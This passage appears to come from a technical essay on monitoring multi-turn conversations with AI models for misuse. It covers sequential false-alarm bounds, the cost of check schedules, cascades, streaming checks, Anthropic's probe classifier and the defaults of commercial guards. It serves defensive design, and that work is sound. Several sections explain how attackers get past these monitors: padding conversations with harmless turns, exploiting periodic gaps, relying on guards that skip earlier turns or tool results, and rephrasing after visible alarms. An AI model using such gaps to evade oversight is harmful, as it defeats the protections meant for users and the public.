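A threshold that gives the right overall false positive rate can still flag long conversations much more often than short ones. Suppose half of a service's innocent conversations have 4 turns and half have 36, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of turns. If errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 0.2% of the short conversations and 1.8% of the long ones, or 1% overall.

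Sheta and colleagues recommend thresholds that account for conversation length, and Schirmer and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each step, but neither team tested its proposal. During a live conversation, a length-based threshold can use only the number of turns so far, because the final length is unknown.

One way to do this is to set a false-alarm budget for the whole conversation and give each turn a share. However the errors are correlated, the false positive rate can't exceed the sum of the shares. If the budget is 1% and turn $t$ gets

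$$\frac{1\%}{t(t+1)}$$

the first three turns get 0.50%, 0.17% and 0.08%. The shares never add up to more than 1%, even if the conversation goes on forever.

By turn 20, however, the share is about 0.0024%, so the threshold must be high enough to flag only one innocent conversation in 42,000 at that turn. An attacker who chats about the weather for 19 turns would then be unlikely to be caught. The operator could renew the budget every 20 turns, but innocent users with long conversations would again face a growing risk of a false alarm. Any fixed cap on false alarms in conversations of unlimited length forces the same choice, because the chance of a first false alarm at each turn must shrink towards zero as the conversation continues.

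### Sequential tests with a capped error

An ordinary statistical test with a 1% error rate keeps that rate only if the analyst decides in advance when to look at the result. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2020), in *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales*, give the example of a laboratory that analyses its data after every new subject and decides each time whether to continue. An ordinary test no longer guarantees its error rate when used this way, and a classifier that runs after every message has the same problem.

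Some sequential tests keep the guarantee however often one looks. They start with an evidence total of 1 and multiply it by a factor at every turn. The factor is above 1 if the turn looks more like part of an attack, and below 1 if it looks more like part of an innocent conversation. The total behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and keeps betting that the user is an attacker. If the user is innocent and the bets are fair, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, and the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1 in 100. If $E_t$ is the total after turn $t$, then in an innocent conversation

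$$P\left(E_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{at some turn}\right) \le \alpha$$

To limit false alarms to 1% of innocent conversations, the operator sets $\alpha = 0.01$ and raises an alarm when the total reaches 100. Such a total is an e-process, and the bound on false alarms is Ville's inequality.

Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026), in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, apply the rule to software that follows objects in video. They state that the rule assumes the expected total is at most 1 whenever one chooses to stop, if nothing is wrong. The turns don't need to be independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves this for AI agents that sometimes act unsafely. The proof requires only that the chance of an unsafe event never exceeds a reference rate fixed in advance, whatever has happened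 so far.

Suppose a classifier flags 5% of innocent turns and 30% of attack turns. A flag multiplies the total by 0.30/0.05, or 6, and an unflagged turn multiplies it by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. In innocent conversations the average factor is exactly 1. The total reaches 100 if the classifier flags three turns within the first five, four within the first 12, or five within the first 19. The table compares an alarm at 100 with an alarm at the first flag. It assumes that turns are independent and that attacks start at turn 1.

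| Outcome | Alarm at the first flag | Alarm when the total reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent conversations stopped by turn 20 | 64% | 0.4% |
| The same, if the classifier flags 10% of innocent turns | 88% | 4.9% |
| Attacks caught by turn 5 | 83% | 16% |
| Attacks caught by turn 20 | 99.9% | 74% |

The cap protects nearly all innocent users, but the rule catches only 16% of attacks by turn 5. A patient attacker can also exploit the rule, because its running total doesn't reset the way CUSUM's does. Ten unflagged turns reduce the total to about 0.05, and the alarm then needs five flags in a row instead of three.

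The second row shows the effect of calibration drift. Suppose many students start using the service to prepare for a computer security exam, and the classifier now flags 10% of innocent turns. The average factor rises to 1.26, so the bets now favour the gambler. The false positive rate reaches 4.9%, well above the 1% maximum the operator calculated.

The factors can also be wrong from the start, because an operator has to estimate them from data. Sadhuka and colleagues tested a variant of the $1/\alpha$ rule on agents answering questions, and it wrongly flagged 41% of successful attempts against a cap of 40%. Schirmer and colleagues found that the rule exceeded its caps of 5% and 10% on mathematical problems solved by one of their two models.

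To repair this, Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold from the highest totals in the calibration data instead of using $1/\alpha$. False positives fell from 41% to 31%, and recall fell from 84% to 78%. Calibrating the raw scores the same way, without accumulating evidence, gave 12% false positives but only 36% recall. These figures are for detecting agents' mistakes rather than attacks, and no chat service could accept a 40% cap on false positives. In the failed and successful attacks that Schirmer and colleagues tested, the calibrated totals caught more than a simple threshold did, but later. The repaired rule also depends on live traffic continuing to resemble the calibration data, so the students would make it fail too.

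### What each error costs

The false positive rate to aim for depends on how much harm the errors do, which none of these methods determines. The people wrongly stopped include the nurse, the security student and developers whose ordinary instructions look like code injection. Some lose a minute, while others stop asking about a subject they need for their work. False positives also accumulate across conversations. At DeepContext's rate of 3.5%, someone who starts 30 conversations a month has about a two-in-three chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

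A missed attack might produce a crude joke, or it might tell the man on Mill Road where to wait. The harm also depends on whether the attacker could easily have found the same information elsewhere.

Let $C_F$ be the cost of a false alarm, $C_M$ the cost of a missed attack, and $p$ the probability that the conversation is an attack. An alarm has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_F$, and staying silent has an expected cost of $pC_M$. The alarm is worth raising when

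$$p \ge \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If a missed attack is as bad as 50 false alarms, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. In the locksmith example, the probability of an attack is 0.2% at turn 1 and 5% at turn 4, so an operator who weighs errors this way would wait at turn 1 and raise an alarm at turn 4 if the next reply could do harm.

The probability in the formula must be the one for real traffic, which can be very different from the classifier's score. Suppose half the conversations in the training data were attacks, and the classifier gives a conversation a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If one real conversation in 1,000 is an attack, the odds shrink by a factor of 999, to 9 to 999, and the probability is only about 0.9%. For a probability of 2%, the score would have to be about 0.95.

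If a missed attack is still as bad as 50 false alarms, DeepContext would be barely worth using at one attack in 1,000 conversations. Catching 830 attacks would make up for 41,500 false alarms, and the detector would raise about 35,000. If a missed attack were only as bad as 40 false alarms, catching the same attacks would make up for 33,200, and the operator would do better without the detector at that threshold. A higher threshold might still be worthwhile, because the conversations that only just trigger an alarm are less likely to be attacks than the average flagged one.

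For the most dangerous subjects, the formula can give a threshold too low for any service to want. If a missed attack is as bad as 100,000 false alarms, the threshold is 0.001%, far below a base rate of 0.1%, so the operator would have to stop a conversation before knowing anything about it. It makes more sense to refuse to discuss the subject with anyone, or to respond to alarms in a way that disrupts innocent users much less than stopping their conversations.

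## Which check to run at which moment

A conversation of 20 turns gives an operator 20 moments at which to run a classifier, and most of the cost depends on how much the classifier reads each time. If every turn is 300 tokens long, a check on the full history at turn $t$ reads $300t$ tokens. Running that check at every turn of a conversation with $n$ turns takes

$$300 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + n) = 150\,n(n+1)$$

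tokens, or 63,000 for 20 turns.

| Schedule | Tokens read in 20 turns | Tokens read in 40 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Latest turn, at every turn | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Last five turns, at every turn | 27,000 | 57,000 |
| Full history, at every turn | 63,000 | 246,000 |
| Full history, at every fourth turn | 18,000 | 66,000 |
| Latest turn at every turn, plus full history on 5% of turns | 9,150 | 24,300 |

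The last row assumes that full-history checks are equally likely at every turn. Checking 5% of 20 turns means one check, which reads 3,150 tokens on average. If that check always came at the last turn, it would read 6,000 tokens and the total would be 12,000.

Running the full-history check only before each reply takes 10 checks instead of 20, and those checks read 30,000 tokens in total. Reusing stored computations can reduce the work further, as can a stateful model that carries a summary forward. Classifiers also differ in price per token. If the single-turn classifier costs a third as much per token as the full-history one, the last row costs the same as running the full-history classifier on 5,150 tokens.

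Checking every fourth turn uses about twice as much compute as the mixed schedule in the last row, and it leaves gaps. A revealing message at a random turn waits an average of 1.5 turns for the next check, while in a chat the reply is only one turn away. An attacker who works out the schedule can also exploit the gaps. Checking each turn with a probability of one in four makes the timing unpredictable, but the average wait rises to three turns, and any single wait can be arbitrarily long. Periodic checks make more sense for auditing, where nobody is waiting for a reply.

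### Checks that an event triggers

An operator can also run the check that needs more compute only after particular events, such as a sensitive subject coming up. Cunningham and colleagues cite systems at OpenAI in which a fast classifier only decides whether a message is about a high-risk area such as biology, and a more compute-intensive check runs if it is. Recognising a subject is easier than recognising an intention. Biology students will often trigger the second check, but they won't notice it. A topic trigger would miss the man on Mill Road, though, because cafés wouldn't be on a list of dangerous subjects.

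A refusal followed by another attempt takes even less work to detect, because the system itself issued the refusal. Many innocent people rephrase a question after a refusal, so this trigger justifies little more than a closer look. It also requires a record of the refusal. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library, which developers use to add checks to their applications, advises them to add a message to the stored conversation only after it passes the checks, so that the model doesn't receive a blocked message again with every later request. A later check on the stored conversation will then miss the first attempt, so a developer who wants to use this trigger has to record the block somewhere else.

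The third useful time to run a check is when the assistant asks to use a tool, because sending an email or deleting a file can do harm that no later check will undo. Microsoft says its Foundry service can check an agent at four points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool checks are still in preview. OpenAI's library checks before and after each tool call whether the action fits what the user wanted. The Google DeepMind defence that held up when attackers adapted to it works in much the same way.

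Some guards don't cover tools. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, a guardrail attached to a conversation through that API doesn't evaluate tool results or the arguments the model sends to tools. If a tool fetches an email that contains a stranger's instructions, the guardrail doesn't check them. AWS's *Concepts* describes a separate service that could fill this gap by letting developers request a set of checks for each step of an agent's work.

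### What a cascade cannot catch

A cascade runs a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on what the cheap one flags. Suppose there are 100 attacks, of which the first stage would flag 90 and the second stage, if it saw them all, would flag 95. The ten attacks that the first stage misses never reach the second. The cascade therefore catches 90 at most, and only if the second stage flags everything it receives. If the two stages make independent errors, recall is

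$$0.90 \times 0.95 = 0.855$$

or about 86%. In the worst case, the five attacks that the second stage misses are all among the 90, and the cascade catches 85.

False positives fall in the same way. If the first stage flags 10% of innocent conversations and the second would flag 1%, the cascade flags at most 1%, and only 0.1% if the errors are independent. An operator can therefore use a low threshold on the first stage. Suppose a lower threshold raises the first stage's recall to 98% and sends 20% of turns to the second stage instead of 5%. The cascade's recall can then be at most 95%, the limit set by the second stage, and checking 20 turns takes 18,600 tokens instead of 9,150.

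Lowering the threshold helps less if the first stage reads only the latest turn. The question about the café on Mill Road might score 0.02 on its own, so the first stage wouldn't pass it to the classifier that could have connected it to the earlier messages. Part of the money this cascade saves comes from not running that classifier on the attacks for which the full history matters most.

The first stage therefore needs some context of its own, perhaps from a running summary or a sum of earlier scores. Alternatively, the operator can run the second stage at a few fixed turns, whatever the first stage finds. Full-history checks at turns 10 and 20 add 9,000 tokens. Sending a random sample of unflagged conversations to the second stage is also worthwhile, because the operator otherwise can't tell how much the first stage misses.

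### Waiting for the reply

A check on the user's message can stop an attack before the assistant writes anything, but the message may contain little evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found that when attackers hid a request by splitting it into pieces, the attack often became detectable only after the model started to answer, because the answer reassembled the pieces. In the automated attacks that got past GradSafe, most of the harmful content was also in the replies.

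Waiting for that evidence delays the reply. Suppose an assistant writes 50 tokens a second and its reply is 600 tokens long. If the operator holds the reply until a classifier has read all of it, the user sees nothing for more than 12 seconds. If the user sees each word immediately and the classifier reads the reply in blocks of 100 tokens, the classifier doesn't read a harmful passage that starts at token 210 until token 300, when the user has already seen 90 tokens of it. The operator can also hold back each block until the classifier has read it. The user then waits a little over two seconds for the first words, and the classifier can stop the block with the harmful passage before it appears, if the first 90 tokens of the passage are enough to recognise it.

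AWS lets developers either hold back each piece of a reply until the guardrail has assessed it or send it while the assessment continues in the background. When Microsoft (2023) introduced a similar background mode, it warned that users might receive some harmful content that the normal filter would have caught, and it limited the feature to approved customers.

A check on the user's message can run while the assistant composes its reply, as OpenAI's library does with its jailbreak check. The user waits longer only if the check finishes after the reply, but the operator also pays for replies that the check then blocks. An agent with tools must still wait for the verdict before it acts, or it may do something like send an email before the check flags the message.

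A classifier that reads both the request and the reply can still fail. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers meant to stop a model from helping with bomb-making. They considered a classifier broken if a threshold strict enough to stop every successful attack would also refuse more than 5% of ordinary requests. Two versions of Meta's Llama Guard 2 that read both the request and the reply broke under four of the five kinds of attack. A classifier that read only the reply, but ran on the much stronger GPT-4o, broke under one of the four kinds they tried on it.

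Their own classifier also used GPT-4o, read both the request and the response, and worked through a checklist. It withstood four kinds of attack, but one of 321 existing jailbreaks consistently got through, and the classifier had no adjustable threshold that could have stopped it. All of these models are old now, but the comparison suggests that the strength of the underlying model mattered at least as much as whether the classifier read the request.

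### How Anthropic's classifier became cheaper

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. People competing for bounties attacked each one. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

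| Design | Compute, relative to the first design | Serious weaknesses found | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier whose score is combined with the probe's | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

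The exchange classifier, which scores each reply in the context of the request, uses 50% more compute than the first design because a larger model reads the replies. The third design reduces compute with a cascade whose first model uses about a third as much as the second.

The cascaded system uses 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but only part of that reduction comes from the cascade. Replacing the exchange classifier with a newer, more efficient model had already cut compute by a factor of three, so the cascade contributes a factor of about 1.8. The small model accounted for 77% of the remaining compute because it still had to read everything.

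The fourth design therefore replaces the small model with a linear probe. As Claude reads and writes, it produces large sets of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each one by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. Claude computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

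Claude's activations also reflect the conversation it has already read, so in principle the probe has some of the context that a low-compute check on single turns lacks. The main results don't separate attacks spread over several turns from other attacks, so they don't show how well this works.

The training method affects what the probe's score means. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one share an opening, ordinary training pushes the opening's score towards 0.5, as copied labels do in a balanced dataset. Cunningham and colleagues instead give most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training so that a single odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. The score is therefore closer to a judgement that harm has appeared than to a forecast that it will.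 That suits a system that has to stop a reply partway through, but it wouldn't warn of an attack several turns ahead.

In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier. The system flagged and refused 0.05% of queries, or roughly one in every 110 exchanges that reached the second classifier. The final score is a weighted average of the two models' log-odds, with 55% of the weight on the probe. On a set of about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, combining the two models worked better than using either alone, apparently because they made different mistakes. Attacks that the probe doesn't send to the second classifier still get through.

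Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The system's refusal rate was 0.05%, which Anthropic describes as 87% lower than the original system's, based on the 0.38% it reported in 2025. The version of the older design in the table refused 0.073%, which makes the reduction about a third. The final system refused slightly more than either of the two designs before it.

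The differences in robustness are less certain than the differences in cost. Attackers found one weakness in the fourth design in 198,000 attempts. At the third design's rate, they would have found about 1.7, so the result is no real evidence that the fourth design is safer. At the first design's rate, they would have found 3.7, which is better evidence of an improvement but not conclusive. The bounty rules and target questions also changed between tests, which makes the comparisons less certain.

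No bounty hunter found a single method that got all eight questions answered in comparable detail on the third or fourth design. Experts outside the bounty programme did find such methods for the third design, using automated tools and considerable effort, so a low count from a bounty doesn't measure what a determined team could do. The third design needed much less compute than the exchange classifier, and attackers found serious weaknesses in both at about the same rate per attempt. But they needed fewer hours to find each weakness in the third design (33 on average), so it may have been somewhat easier to break. This isn't strong evidence, because the exchange classifier's average comes from only two weaknesses.

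### What deployed guards read by default

The guards that companies sell or give away often check much less of a conversation than Anthropic's does. The table shows default settings from the companies' documentation: Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, Microsoft's page on the classic version of Foundry, AWS's page on the Converse API, OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* and Cisco's *Multi-turn context*.

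| Guard | What a check reads by default | Earlier turns included |
|---|---|---|
| Model Armor (Google) | One prompt or one response | None |
| Foundry classic (Microsoft) | The latest user message | None |
| Bedrock Guardrails (AWS) | The messages in the request | All those the developer sends |
| Guardrails library (OpenAI) | The latest input and recent turns | Up to 10 turns in total |
| DefenseClaw (Cisco) | The content that the application passes to it | None automatically |

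With the Google or Microsoft default, the check would receive only the café question from the Mill Road conversation. With OpenAI's default, it would receive all five messages, but ten later questions about trains would push out the revealing messages.

Google also discourages developers from working around its limit. Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* tells them to submit only the latest user message, not the conversation history. AWS's guardrail receives more text by default, but developers can restrict it to the latest message. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has a setting that does this to reduce costs in long conversations. A guardrail that receives every message may still not assess them together, so developers should test whether it catches attacks that no single message reveals.

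DefenseClaw stores the 10 most recent turns for each of up to 200 sessions, drops a session after 30 minutes, and can count repeated phrases that look like injected instructions. Cisco warns its documentation writers not to call this a multi-turn detector. The guard's main functions check only the content they receive, and customers cannot configure the length of the history.

OpenAI tested its jailbreak check on 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks. Developers can choose which language model makes the judgement, and the choice has a large effect.

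| Model | AUC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 0.999 | 100% | 3.0 seconds |
| gpt-5 | 0.994 | 99.7% | 7.4 seconds |
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 0.928 | 0% | 1.5 seconds |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.813 | 0% | 7.1 seconds |

The default model has a respectable AUC, but no threshold let it catch any attacks while flagging at most 1% of innocent conversations. At the threshold that catches 90% of attacks, its precision implies that it flagged about 3% of innocent conversations. These probably received its highest scores, in which case raising the threshold can't remove them. The larger gpt-4.1 takes twice as long and looks almost perfect, but it also wrote the innocent conversations, as tidy five-turn dialogues. GradSafe's threshold failed badly when moved from similar conversations to real ones.

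Parloa, which sells voice agents to call centres, describes a guard that reads the full history at every turn. In an example from *Inside Conversation Defense* (Luque Pérez, 2026), a caller says a supervisor has already verified him and asks for the social security number on file. The guard's transcript marks the system's own records as trusted and the caller's words as untrusted, so the guard can detect that no verification took place. The history is useful here because it contradicts the caller. In other attacks, the guard has to infer a purpose from the caller's words alone.

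Parloa runs its check while the main model composes its reply, and claims the check takes a median of 284 milliseconds, based on 20 timed requests. On 1,803 test conversations, it reports a precision of 97.4% and a recall of 91.2%, with 4.7% of legitimate callers wrongly flagged. These figures imply that about two-thirds of the test conversations must have been attacks. With the same error rates, precision would be about 2% if one call in 1,000 were an attack.

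A schedule also needs a rule for checks that fail to run. By default, OpenAI's library treats a crashed check as if it had found nothing, and the conversation continues. Parloa's guard tries up to three times and then blocks the reply. OpenAI's default avoids interrupting every user during an outage, but it leaves the system without that check until someone notices.

### Responses milder than blocking

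Whether to raise an alarm at turn 4 depends on what the alarm triggers. It can start a closer check, prompt the assistant to ask what the user is trying to do, restrict the assistant's answers or tools, send the conversation to a human reviewer, or block the conversation. Milder responses disrupt an innocent user less, so the operator can use them on weaker evidence, but they also do less to stop an attacker.

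The cost-based threshold for blocking extends to these cases. Let $c$ be the cost of a response to an innocent user, $e$ the share of an attack's harm that it prevents, $C_M$ the cost of a missed attack and $p$ the probability of an attack. The expected benefit of the response is

$$p\,e\,C_M - (1-p)\,c$$

and the operator should choose the response with the highest value, or do nothing if every value is negative. The table uses invented costs in which blocking an innocent user costs 1 and a missed attack costs 50.

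| Response | Cost to an innocent user | Share of harm prevented | Best choice when the probability of an attack is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a clarifying question | 0.05 | 30% | 0.33% to 0.6% |
| Restrict answers or tools | 0.2 | 80% | 0.6% to 7.4% |
| Block the conversation | 1 | 100% | above 7.4% |

If blocking were the only option, the operator would start blocking at about 2%. With milder responses also available, the operator acts as early as 0.33% but doesn't block until 7.4%, so it responds to attackers sooner and blocks fewer innocent users.

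With these costs, the operator in the locksmith example would do nothing at turn 1, when the probability of an attack was 0.2%. At turn 4, when it was 5%, the assistant would suggest calling a locksmith without explaining how to open the door, which is still decent advice for a locked-out tenant. At turn 6, when it was 50%, the operator would block all four remaining conversations, including those of the two house-sitters.

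A closer check is usually the mildest response, because the user notices at most a short delay. SafeDream's simulations for inconclusive cases are one example. But even a better classifier can't tell the burglars from the tenants at turn 4 without new text. A clarifying question produces some, but the burglars can lie in their answers, which is why the question gets only 30% in the table.

Human reviewers can consider things that a classifier can't, such as the user's explanation, but they are slow. Reviewing DeepContext's roughly 35,000 false alarms per million conversations would take 1,750 hours at three minutes each, and would expose innocent people's messages to strangers. Review works better for deciding what to do about an account than for deciding whether to send the next reply. Microsoft uses it that way when it monitors the businesses that rent its models. After confirming abuse,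 it emails the customer, usually allows time to explain or fix the problem, and may suspend access if the abuse continues.

Commercial guards support some of these responses. Model Armor can log a violation without blocking it, and Google recommends starting in that mode to see how much the guard would block. Microsoft's guardrails can attach a warning without blocking, but only for models, so an agent's guardrail has to block whatever it flags. When a tool check fails, OpenAI's library by default rejects only that call, so the agent can continue and explain the problem to the user. AWS's separate checking service only returns scores, and the developer's application handles the response.

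Visible responses also show an attacker which message raised suspicion. Someone who gets a clarifying question after mentioning an empty house can start a new conversation and leave the house out. Closer checks and log entries don't reveal this, so it makes sense to use them first when the evidence is weak and the next reply can't do much harm.
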